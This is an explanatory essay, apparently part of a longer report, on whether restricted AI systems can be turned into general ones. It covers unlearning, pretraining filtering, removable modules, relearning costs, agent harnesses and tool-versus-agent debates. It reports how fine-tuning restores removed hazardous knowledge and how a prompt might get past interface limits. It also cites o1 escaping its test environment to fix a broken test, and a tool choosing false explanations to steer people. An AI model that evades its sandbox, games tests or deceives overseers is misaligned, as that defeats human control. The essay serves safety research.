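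More damage slowed relearning, but repair then took more computation. A small amount (α of 0.2) helped with Korean, but arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as full retraining on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

The method worked less well on an existing general model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test was 4.88 per cent lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student model too briefly, on data equal to 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining corpus. A developer with a larger budget might do better, but nobody has yet shown this for a large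 model.

### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

A developer who pretrains a new model can try to keep an unwanted ability from forming. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, using related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving the relevant documents out of the data for some of the models.

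Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version sent the flagged documents from a later stage to a small classifier, which put some of them back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, so the researchers had to fix the test. On a version that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

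O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance when the test ended, after 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards had withstood, but only 0.06 per cent of the number of tokens used in pretraining. They agree that this is not a large amount of training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to obtain. Earlier researchers had spent over $200,000 making the documents and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used.

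Filtering whole documents from training data is crude, because a page about farming may contain two sentences of medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical or not. In one version, the network received the marked tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

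Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to reduce medical content, and compared each with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

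The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knew about medicine at the end of pretraining, not how hard the subject would be to teach it. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, the model with medical tokens replaced needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger filtered models lagged further behind unfiltered ones in medical knowledge, but they needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to catch up. This relative amount fell with size for every method, most steeply for RMU.

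Rathi and Radford warn that the first of these trends might also reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. In their experiments, even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, though a developer could compensate by removing more text and training a larger model.

### Making a subject harder to learn

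Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, withheld medical text from their models and also trained them to be bad at medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and pretrained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that increased the model's error on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research articles each model needed to match one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

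With document filtering alone, relearning took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at about a billion. With the added suppression, it took 0.39 million and 2.09 million, so at the largest size relearning took about 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The model's general performance hardly changed, although it lost some knowledge of biology.

The larger models had also received about nine times as much pretraining as the smallest ones, so the training needed to undo suppression fell from about 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of pretraining. The advantage was also smaller on medical exam questions, where the suppressed and token-filtered models had reached about the same level by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs.

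The experiment is also a partial check on Rathi and Radford's result. At a billion parameters, restoring a token-filtered model took about twice as much medical text as restoring a document-filtered one. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine at 1.8 billion. The two studies used different model sizes and removed different amounts of text, so the lower ratio is not clearly a failure to replicate, but filtering tokens may help less than the earlier figures suggest.

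### Knowledge in removable parts

Pruning an ordinary network is difficult because its skills spread across many shared neurons. A developer can try to prevent this by choosing before training which weights will store a subject. *Gradient Routing (2024)* describes the basic method, in which only the chosen weights may change when the network trains on marked material, and the developer deletes them afterwards. In a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers marked just 20 tokens related to virology. After deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's error was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biological text, but only 0.032 higher on general web pages.

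Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and applied it to the biology in English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched off those weights during training on a random tenth of the other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The other nine-tenths could change every weight.

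The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text about biology mostly changes those weights too. The researchers measured this in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny. The method also made general training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

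A single training run can supply many different restricted models if the model has several removable parts. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They judged each version by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. An ideal restricted model would score at least 1 on what it should know and 0 on what it should not. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave nearly the same results as filtering the subject out of the training data. Fine-tuning also restored knowledge more slowly after a module was removed than after unlearning, but this test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues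 expect at least partial recovery with more.

Here, how hard the restriction is to reverse depends on who is doing it. The developer keeps the modules and can restore the full model with almost no effort by switching them on. A customer who receives the weights without the virology module has to retrain the model on virology, which could be expensive.

Moving knowledge into a removable part after pretraining seems much harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* tries this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, process each token. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to use them for hazardous biology, and then deleted them. Before a further clean-up stage, the remaining network still scored 64.3 per cent on a biology test where guessing gives about 25 per cent, so much of the knowledge had stayed in the original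 weights.

### Comparing the costs

The table sets the measured relearning costs beside the amount of pretraining. It counts only tokens about the removed subject.

| Experiment | Restriction | Tokens to match an unrestricted model | Relative to pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 0.35% |
| | Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | 2.3% |
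| | Filtering out biology and related articles | 92 million | 2.5% |
| | Removable weights | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
| | Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology, 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering documents | Still resistant at 305 million | Still resistant at 0.06% |

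Within each experiment, deeper restrictions generally take more training to undo, but the amount varies enormously between experiments. Reversing filtering took 85 million tokens in one experiment and 100,000 in another, although the second model was four times the size.

The difference probably comes mostly from the performance that the restricted models had to match. The unrestricted model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and the researchers tested it on more of those articles, so its performance was hard to match. Restoring biology after filtering took about two-thirds as much biological text as the unrestricted model had used, while restoring it after unlearning took about a tenth. Glarou and Jaggi's unrestricted model had trained on educational web pages, but they tested it on research articles. Fine-tuning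 on research articles let a restricted model catch up partly by learning how such articles are written, perhaps without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues used exam-style questions, which depend less on writing style. The amount of training needed to relearn a subject therefore means little unless the test is also specified.

There is also a dispute about what slow relearning proves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models (2026)* puts the argument in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If H is the set of excluded documents and Θ is the trained weights, perfect filtering gives:

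I(H; Θ) = 0

The weights then contain no information about those particular documents, but the equation doesn't limit how fast the network would learn from them later. The network may already have learned much of what it needs from harmless text, and two networks with identical outputs can differ in how readily they learn. The paper reports that changing a model's weights, without altering its outputs or training data, reversed which of two models relearned more slowly. Slow relearning is an obstacle for anyone retraining the model, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

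### Missing knowledge and missing skill

A user can make up for some gaps in a model's knowledge without training it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still find the relevant sentence in a passage and apply it to the question.

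How hard it is for the model to relearn a missing fact therefore doesn't matter if the user already has it. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may offer little extra help in that case. How much it helps depends on how much work remains once the facts are available. A model that can combine 50 supplied documents into a plan is more useful than one that can only repeat them, and filtering out facts does little to prevent a model from combining documents this way.

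A missing skill is harder to supply than missing knowledge. A passage about multiplication helps a network that has lost the skill only if the network can follow the procedure. Models can learn some simple rules from examples in a prompt, but a skill that takes extensive practice probably has to be trained into the weights. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is one of the few that removed a skill of this kind. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text containing medical knowledge, though ideally they would remove the text that improves medical ability, which is not always the same text.

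O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language, which doesn't depend on particular facts. General reasoning would presumably be even harder to filter out, because nearly every kind of text involves it, and removing all the text that teaches a model to reason would leave little to train on.

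### From restoring a topic to restoring generality

All the topic-filtered models were still general by the definition used here. A model that knows no medicine can write a letter, explain a contract and learn medicine from textbooks. Relearning medicine took little training partly because the models already had the language and reasoning that medical text relies on. A system that had also lost those would need far more training, so the small percentages in the table can't be used to estimate how much training would make a narrow system general.

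They may also be too high for a general model that has only been restricted to a narrow task. The documentation assistant still has its knowledge of physics and its ability to write poetry, so a single change that stops it from refusing could make most of its abilities available again, without further training in each subject.

Distillation might produce something in between. A developer could restrict a general model to customer service and train a new network only on the resulting conversations about orders and refunds. The student might learn enough language for that job and little else, and making it general could then take nearly a full pretraining run. It might also be a poor assistant, if good service depends on knowledge that the conversations rarely show. Lee and colleagues' experiments leave these possibilities open, because their students learned from their teachers' outputs on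 broad training data and were meant to lose only one ability. To find out how hard it is to make a narrow student general, researchers would have to train students on a single task and then measure how much data and computation they need to perform well on many others.

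## Joining narrow systems together and giving tools autonomy

Most of the conversions considered so far involve training a network. A developer can also leave a system's weights unchanged and connect the system to others, or let it act without human approval. Neither step requires training, so if either made a narrow system general, the conversion would be small by almost any measure.

Connecting systems is meant to increase their generality, while letting a system act without step-by-step direction increases its autonomy. The older debate often conflated the two, because many writers pictured advanced AI as a general system that pursues goals in the world. Both narrow and general systems exist in autonomous and non-autonomous forms.

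| | Supplies information for a person to act on | Acts without step-by-step direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A route planner | A high-frequency trading program |
| **General** | A chatbot that only answers questions | A coding assistant that edits and runs software |

A trading program can place thousands of orders without anyone's approval and still be unable to plan a route.

### Comprehensive AI services

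*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of how narrow systems could add up to a general one. Drexler calls it comprehensive AI services. A *service* is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document, finding a bug and designing an aircraft wing. Complicated services work by calling on simpler ones.

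Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has that ability if one of its services is developing new ones. He expects collections of services to gain this ability gradually, as advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, including those that make up AI research.

Drexler also sketches how the collection would handle a request. A network turns the request into a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Every service has coordinates in the same space, and the request goes to a service close to it. Matching of this kind was already practical in 2019. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million entries within milliseconds, which the online retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. If a request falls in a gap between services, it passes to a slower layer that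 trains a new service for it. Behind that, an even slower layer searches for new architectures, training methods and data.

This scheme depends on keeping learning separate from competence. People automatically learn from what they do, but an AI system can act without learning, learn from data that other systems gathered, and acquire a skill by downloading it. A translation service therefore doesn't need to contain the system that produced it, and its developers can test a fixed version before releasing it. The collection can gain abilities while each finished part stays the same, so no narrow system in it has to become general.

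Whether the collection is a general system, by the definition used here, depends on the service that develops the others. A fixed catalogue can do only what its services already do, but a development service lets the collection take on tasks that nobody prepared it for. Drexler notes that the first use of each new service requires data and computation, which is a modest requirement where data are plentiful. For running a company, the development service would face the same shortage of examples as a human developer. It would also have to interpret a vague request, choose suitable data and judge the result, so most of the collection's generality would come from this one service.

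Drexler's main example of a safe service shows how hard it can be to keep the parts narrow. He imagines a translator trained on an unlimited range of text, with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. He expects optimising it for quality and efficiency to keep its computation focused on translation. Developers have since trained networks on about as broad a range of text, and the networks learned to do far more than one task. A translator built this way might behave as Drexler describes, but it would probably contain a general system restricted to translation.

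He accepts that advanced services would make dangerous general agents easier to build, though he thinks people would have less reason to want them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says he assumes, rather than disputes, that concerns about agents are important. He proposes a way to get general capabilities without building a general agent, but does not claim that the parts would be hard to misuse.

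### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's collection could be deliberately engineered. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how a similar collection might arise without a plan. The paper defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Its *patchwork AGI* hypothesis is that a group of agents with complementary skills could reach this level before any single agent does.

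In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A receives the request and has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results. None of the agents could produce the report alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised systems to remain in use because the strongest general model costs too much for most jobs. The software around an agent also tends to specialise it, since steps that suit one kind of work can get in the way of another. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, they will have few connections. If it becomes nearly free, general ability could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces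 a better *orchestrator*. An orchestrator is a program that splits a job into parts, sends them to other systems and combines the results.

Such a group would be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of fields. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes the hypothesis to mean that the general ability belongs to the network of interactions rather than to any agent in it.

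But an agent that falls short of AGI need not be narrow. Anyone building the four agents in the financial example today would probably use a language model for each and give it different tools. Tomašev and colleagues also compare the group to a company or research institute, which can do things none of its staff could do alone, but those staff are people with general abilities. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if combining narrow systems never produces a general one.

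The gap between single models and groups of models has also narrowed since 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model had come close to the full range of human skills. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claims leading results for one model in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it doesn't cover every task people routinely do, but it leaves fewer abilities for a patchwork of models to add.

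### Twelve specialists and an unfamiliar job

Suppose a relief agency has twelve systems that really are narrow. They transcribe speech, translate, read printed forms, forecast demand, forecast weather, map floods from satellite images, plan routes, schedule trucks, detect fraud, draw charts, diagnose crop diseases and read text aloud. A storm has cut the roads, and the agency needs to get insulin to 40 clinics within three days, which nobody designed any of the systems to do.

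Nine of them could do much of the work. The transcriber and translator turn the clinics' phone messages into text, and the form reader extracts stock levels from their records. The demand forecaster estimates when each clinic will run out. The flood mapper marks flooded roads, the weather forecaster predicts more rain, and the route planner avoids the affected areas. The scheduler assigns the trucks, and the speech program phones the clinics with arrival times.

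Something other than the specialist systems has to plan how these steps connect, which includes choosing the nine systems and putting them in order. Even a simpler job that used six of the twelve, one after another, would have 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 665,280 possible sequences. Something also has to convert the flood map into road closures that the route planner accepts, and allow for insulin spoiling in the heat. It should also consider that a clinic that hasn't phoned may have lost its phone lines.

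Errors also accumulate. If each of the nine steps gives a usable result 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chain works 0.95⁹ ≈ 63 per cent of the time. An orchestrator that caught and repaired half the failures would raise this to 0.975⁹ ≈ 80 per cent, but it would have to detect errors such as an absurd stock figure or a faulty flood map.

If the orchestrator is a fixed script, it may work well in the next flood, but it will fail when a clinic can only be reached by boat, or when the agency wants to plan a vaccination campaign instead. Someone then has to rewrite the script, so the ability to handle a new kind of job comes from the programmer. Drexler's matching method would be more flexible, since it could find a service for each request, but something would still have to divide the job into requests.

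A language model connected to the narrow systems could plausibly manage the insulin, the boats and the vaccination campaign, but it was a general system before anyone connected it to them. It could still draft a delivery plan without them, though its forecasts and routes would be worse. The narrow systems make the combination more skilled, but nearly all of its range comes from the model, because they could do only their own tasks without it.

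A developer might instead train a new network only to orchestrate the twelve specialists. It might just memorise a small set of practice jobs, as the small Transformers in Raventós and colleagues' experiments memorised a limited set of rules, but with a varied enough set it might learn a method that works on unfamiliar jobs. It would also need to understand the requests and know facts such as how insulin behaves in heat. By then the developer would have trained something close to a general system, and the specialists would have saved little of that work.

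Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a patchwork with no central orchestrator, in which agents ask each other for help or buy each other's skills. The agents must then share the planning among themselves. An agent that buys a skill must detect that it lacks one, describe what it needs and judge what it gets. A weather model can't do any of this. If people filled these gaps by doing only narrow jobs, while the agents set the objectives, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. If people did the planning, the twelve systems would just be useful software in an ordinary organisation.

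None of this proves that narrow parts can't make a general whole. No single neuron in a brain or unit in a language model has general abilities. But evolution took a very long time to find such an arrangement, and training took a great deal of computation. There appears to be no example of ordinary narrow products, joined by simple connections, handling a wide range of new jobs without a person or a general model directing them. The easy way to get a general system out of a set of narrow ones is to add a general model that someone else has already trained.

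### Karnofsky's case for tools

Autonomy became a subject of dispute in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (then the name of Yudkowsky's organisation) for assuming that a very capable AI would be an agent. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it.

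Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then displays the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. He thought that most existing software kept these steps separate and that a general AI could too. He thought such an AI could be extremely useful and much safer, because people would see its plans before they were carried out.

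He also answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend what to collect and leave the decision to people. If developers wanted it to improve itself, they could run the process for a set number of rounds and end up with another tool. If rivals were likely to build agents to gain power, he thought the right response was security measures to stop them, since people rushing to build agents would probably ignore theories about how to make agents safe.

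Karnofsky wanted to limit what the system did rather than what it could understand. His tool would be a general system restricted by what it was permitted to do. Such a tool is possible because finding the best action is separate from carrying it out, but that separation also makes the tool easy to convert into a system that acts. In the short program he wrote to illustrate the idea, the last line reports the best action, and a programmer could replace it with a line that carries the action out. Commenters made this point at the time.

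Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argued that displaying a plan is not simple. A planner for general problems can't examine every option, so, like an agent, it needs a method for finding good ones, a model of the world to predict their results, and some grasp of what the user wants. A tool must also explain its recommendations. If a user asked Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. A shorter explanation would require some way of choosing what to leave out. If the program chose explanations by their results, it might choose a false one that led people to take the actions it had scored highly.

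In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion and called the ability to summarise plans nearly the whole problem. He judged a tool slightly safer than an unrestricted agent, because people could stop partway through a plan once they saw what it was doing. His worst cases assume a superintelligent planner whose workings nobody can inspect. One commenter replied that Karnofsky seemed to mean a weaker and more transparent system.

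Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders, all without human approval. People notice the programs that require their approval and overlook the rest.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a tool would be safe, but both of their accounts imply that a good enough tool would be easy to turn into an agent. Karnofsky treats working out the best action and carrying it out as separate steps, and Yudkowsky describes tools and agents as working in much the same way internally. Neither account implies that a route planner would become able to handle other subjects if it also drove the car.

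### Why agents might displace tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one economic and one to do with learning.

The economic reason to give tools autonomy is that people are slow. Suppose an AI system does nine hours of a ten-hour job and a person spends the other hour checking its work. If the system becomes 100 times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours, and the person accounts for 92 per cent of that time. Speeding up the system further would save at most a few minutes, while dropping the check would make the job about twelve times as fast. Competing firms therefore have a strong reason to drop it, even if the system is somewhat worse than the person in other ways.

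Human checking can also stop being useful. Branwen describes advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first the programs caught the players' blunders. Later they proposed most of the moves, and people added a good deal by choosing among them. From around 2007, he writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting mistakes made by the human on the other side, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

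He also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own experience. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from no to yes. With examples from random places, it needs roughly 100 to locate the point to within 1 per cent of the line. If it can always ask about the middle of the remaining stretch, it needs only seven, because seven halvings divide the line into 128 parts. AlphaGo gained the same advantage on a larger scale by playing against itself, which let it learn from positions that no human game contained.

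Branwen adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only report. He concedes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that agents are harder to build, may need far more computation to train, and do not always learn from fewer examples. Regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

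The economic argument is stronger than the learning argument. Many of the choices in the learning argument, such as which examples to train on or which part of an image to examine, happen inside a computer. A company could automate all of them and still sell a product that only gives advice. Language models also acquired most of their abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, the kind of learning that Branwen expected to fall behind.

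Even if both arguments succeed, they are about autonomy, not generality. AlphaGo learned by acting, but this only made it better at Go. An agent in a varied environment may need broad abilities, which gives its developer a reason to build or buy a general model, but letting the agent act doesn't supply those abilities. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* suggests that developers could turn even an AI built to be ignorant of the world into a general agent by retraining it on real-world data. That conversion would involve the costs of training.

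### How language models became agents

A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer can turn it into an agent by writing a program that runs it in a loop. The program lists the available commands in the model's input, such as searching the web or running a file. When the model's output contains a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the output indicates that the task is finished. A basic version takes a few dozen lines of code and doesn't change the model's weights.

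Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line. In 2023 a program called AutoGPT did something similar with GPT-4 and attracted much attention, but it often repeated itself or lost track of its goal. Giving a model permission to act was easy, but making it competent at long tasks took more work. Developers then trained models on tasks that required many steps and the use of tools, so today's agents depend on new weights as well as new software.

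*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that AI companies are making agents because it makes business sense and users want them, much as Branwen had predicted. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, whether or not the developer intends this. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If that is right, a developer can't rely on a strong model to behave as a passive tool just because it is marketed as one. But these models were already general, so this too is weak evidence about a narrow system such as a weather forecaster.

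### What the surrounding software adds

The software that connects a model to a task is called a *harness*. It passes information to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the earlier work remains available. The clearest recent measurements of its effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and is scored on how many actions it uses compared with people.

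In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the record grows too long, replaces it with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, for each reasoning setting.

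| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Off | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, but at different reasoning settings. The adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at the maximum setting and by 80.5 points at the low setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games that both harnesses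 solved, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the explanation.

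Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, makes a larger claim. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, against 30.16 per cent with the standard one. The company is reporting on its own product, and the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

These gains are large, but they don't show that a harness can make a narrow system general. The adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games. It lets the model keep using what the model itself has already worked out. Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation that it devised as it played. AlphaZero's chess network could not accept the games as input, so it would have no discoveries for the same harness to preserve. Differences between language models also suggest that results depend on the model's own abilities. Sol performed far below Astra even with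 its reasoning retained, although the comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of games.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. This is a small working version of Drexler's service that develops new services, with a general model as the developer. Nothing in these tests turned a narrow program into a general one, though Astra made narrow programs easily.

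The results matter more for restricted systems built around a general model. A company might give such a model no tools and no memory between requests, and tests under those limits could make it look far less capable than it is. Astra's score at the low setting rose from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent without any change to its weights. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the gain might be smaller on open-ended work.

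## The argument that restriction only delays general AI

Karnofsky's tool is one version of an *oracle*, a hypothetical general AI that answers questions and takes no other action. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), a survey of proposals for handling the dangers of general AI, says that an oracle could be "relatively easily turned into a free-acting AGI" and that many people would have a reason to do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore don't regard oracles as a solution by themselves. They think oracles would be safer than free-acting systems as long as they stayed oracles, and might be a useful step towards safe free-acting systems.

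Most of the evidence offered for this argument is about motives. Traders profit from programs that are faster and combine more kinds of information, so they would be tempted to let a general system trade without a person vetting each decision. The US military was seeking to have operators of robot weapons supervise and step in when needed, instead of ordering each potentially lethal act. An owner who was dying or losing a war might release even a dangerous system if a small chance of rescue seemed better than near-certain death. Some designers might free a system because they thought advanced minds should have more freedom.

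An oracle could also gain influence without any conversion. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find it difficult to dispute them. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite robots that show soldiers where a sniper is. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, arming the robot only removes a formality.

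*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) draws a similar conclusion about confinement (running an AI in an isolated environment): "at best this will only delay the full outbreak of problems".

But the oracle in this debate is already general, so converting it only adds autonomy. A protein predictor has no general ability to release, so anyone who extends the conclusion to systems restricted to narrow tasks has to explain where the generality would come from.

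### Four premises

The extended argument has four premises:

1. A restricted system either contains general ability or shares its methods with systems that do.
2. The remaining changes are small, as measured by whatever resource limits the people who would make them.
3. Someone able to make the changes will want to.
4. Nothing outside the system's design will stop them.

If all four are true, restriction delays general AI but does not prevent it.

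The argument can look stronger than it is because each premise may seem likely on its own. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent. The argument can also look weaker than it is, because the conversion has to happen only once, anywhere, at any time. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody manages it, the chance over a decade is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it is about 10 per cent. The restriction would probably fail eventually in both cases, so "only a delay" could describe either, but it would last 10 years on average in the first case and 100 in the second.

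### What restricted systems share with general ones

The first premise is easiest to defend for interface and permission limits, because developers usually put them around a general model. A current example of a system with limited autonomy is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes as an alternative to AI agents. It would help people with research, including research on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail on agents that others build, so it would almost certainly be general by the definition used here. Because it would be non-agentic by design, it might be harder to convert than a model with its permissions switched off, but it would still have the general ability.

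The premise also holds for a model that has lost its knowledge of one subject. It becomes doubtful only if the model has also lost most of its language and reasoning ability.

When a system is narrow because of its training, the premise depends on shared methods. One objection is that shared methods prove very little, since a spam filter and ChatGPT may both be neural networks. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* partly answers this by separating the trained product from the learning algorithm that made it. A formula that helps decide who gets parole will never become superintelligent, but the algorithm behind it may be able to learn other things. How much else it can learn varies by algorithm. AlphaZero's could learn new board games but not how to invent rockets.

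So the premise is well supported for Evo 2, whose design came from language modelling, but weak for AlphaFold 2 and close to false for Deep Blue.

### How small the change is, and for whom

A conversion that is easy for a large AI company may be impossible for a customer or a thief. The table lists the resource that each party likely to attempt a conversion would lack.

| Restriction | Likely converter | What they would lack | Is the change small for them? |
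|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | The developer | Broad data, and the computation to pretrain on it | No, unless they could already afford to build a general model |
| Removed abilities | Anyone with the weights | Good data on the missing subject | Usually, for one subject; untested for broad ability |
| Interface limits | The operator | Nothing | Yes |
| Interface limits | A customer | Access to the weights and software | Only if some prompt gets past the software |
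| Permissions | The operator | Nothing | Yes, but it adds only autonomy |

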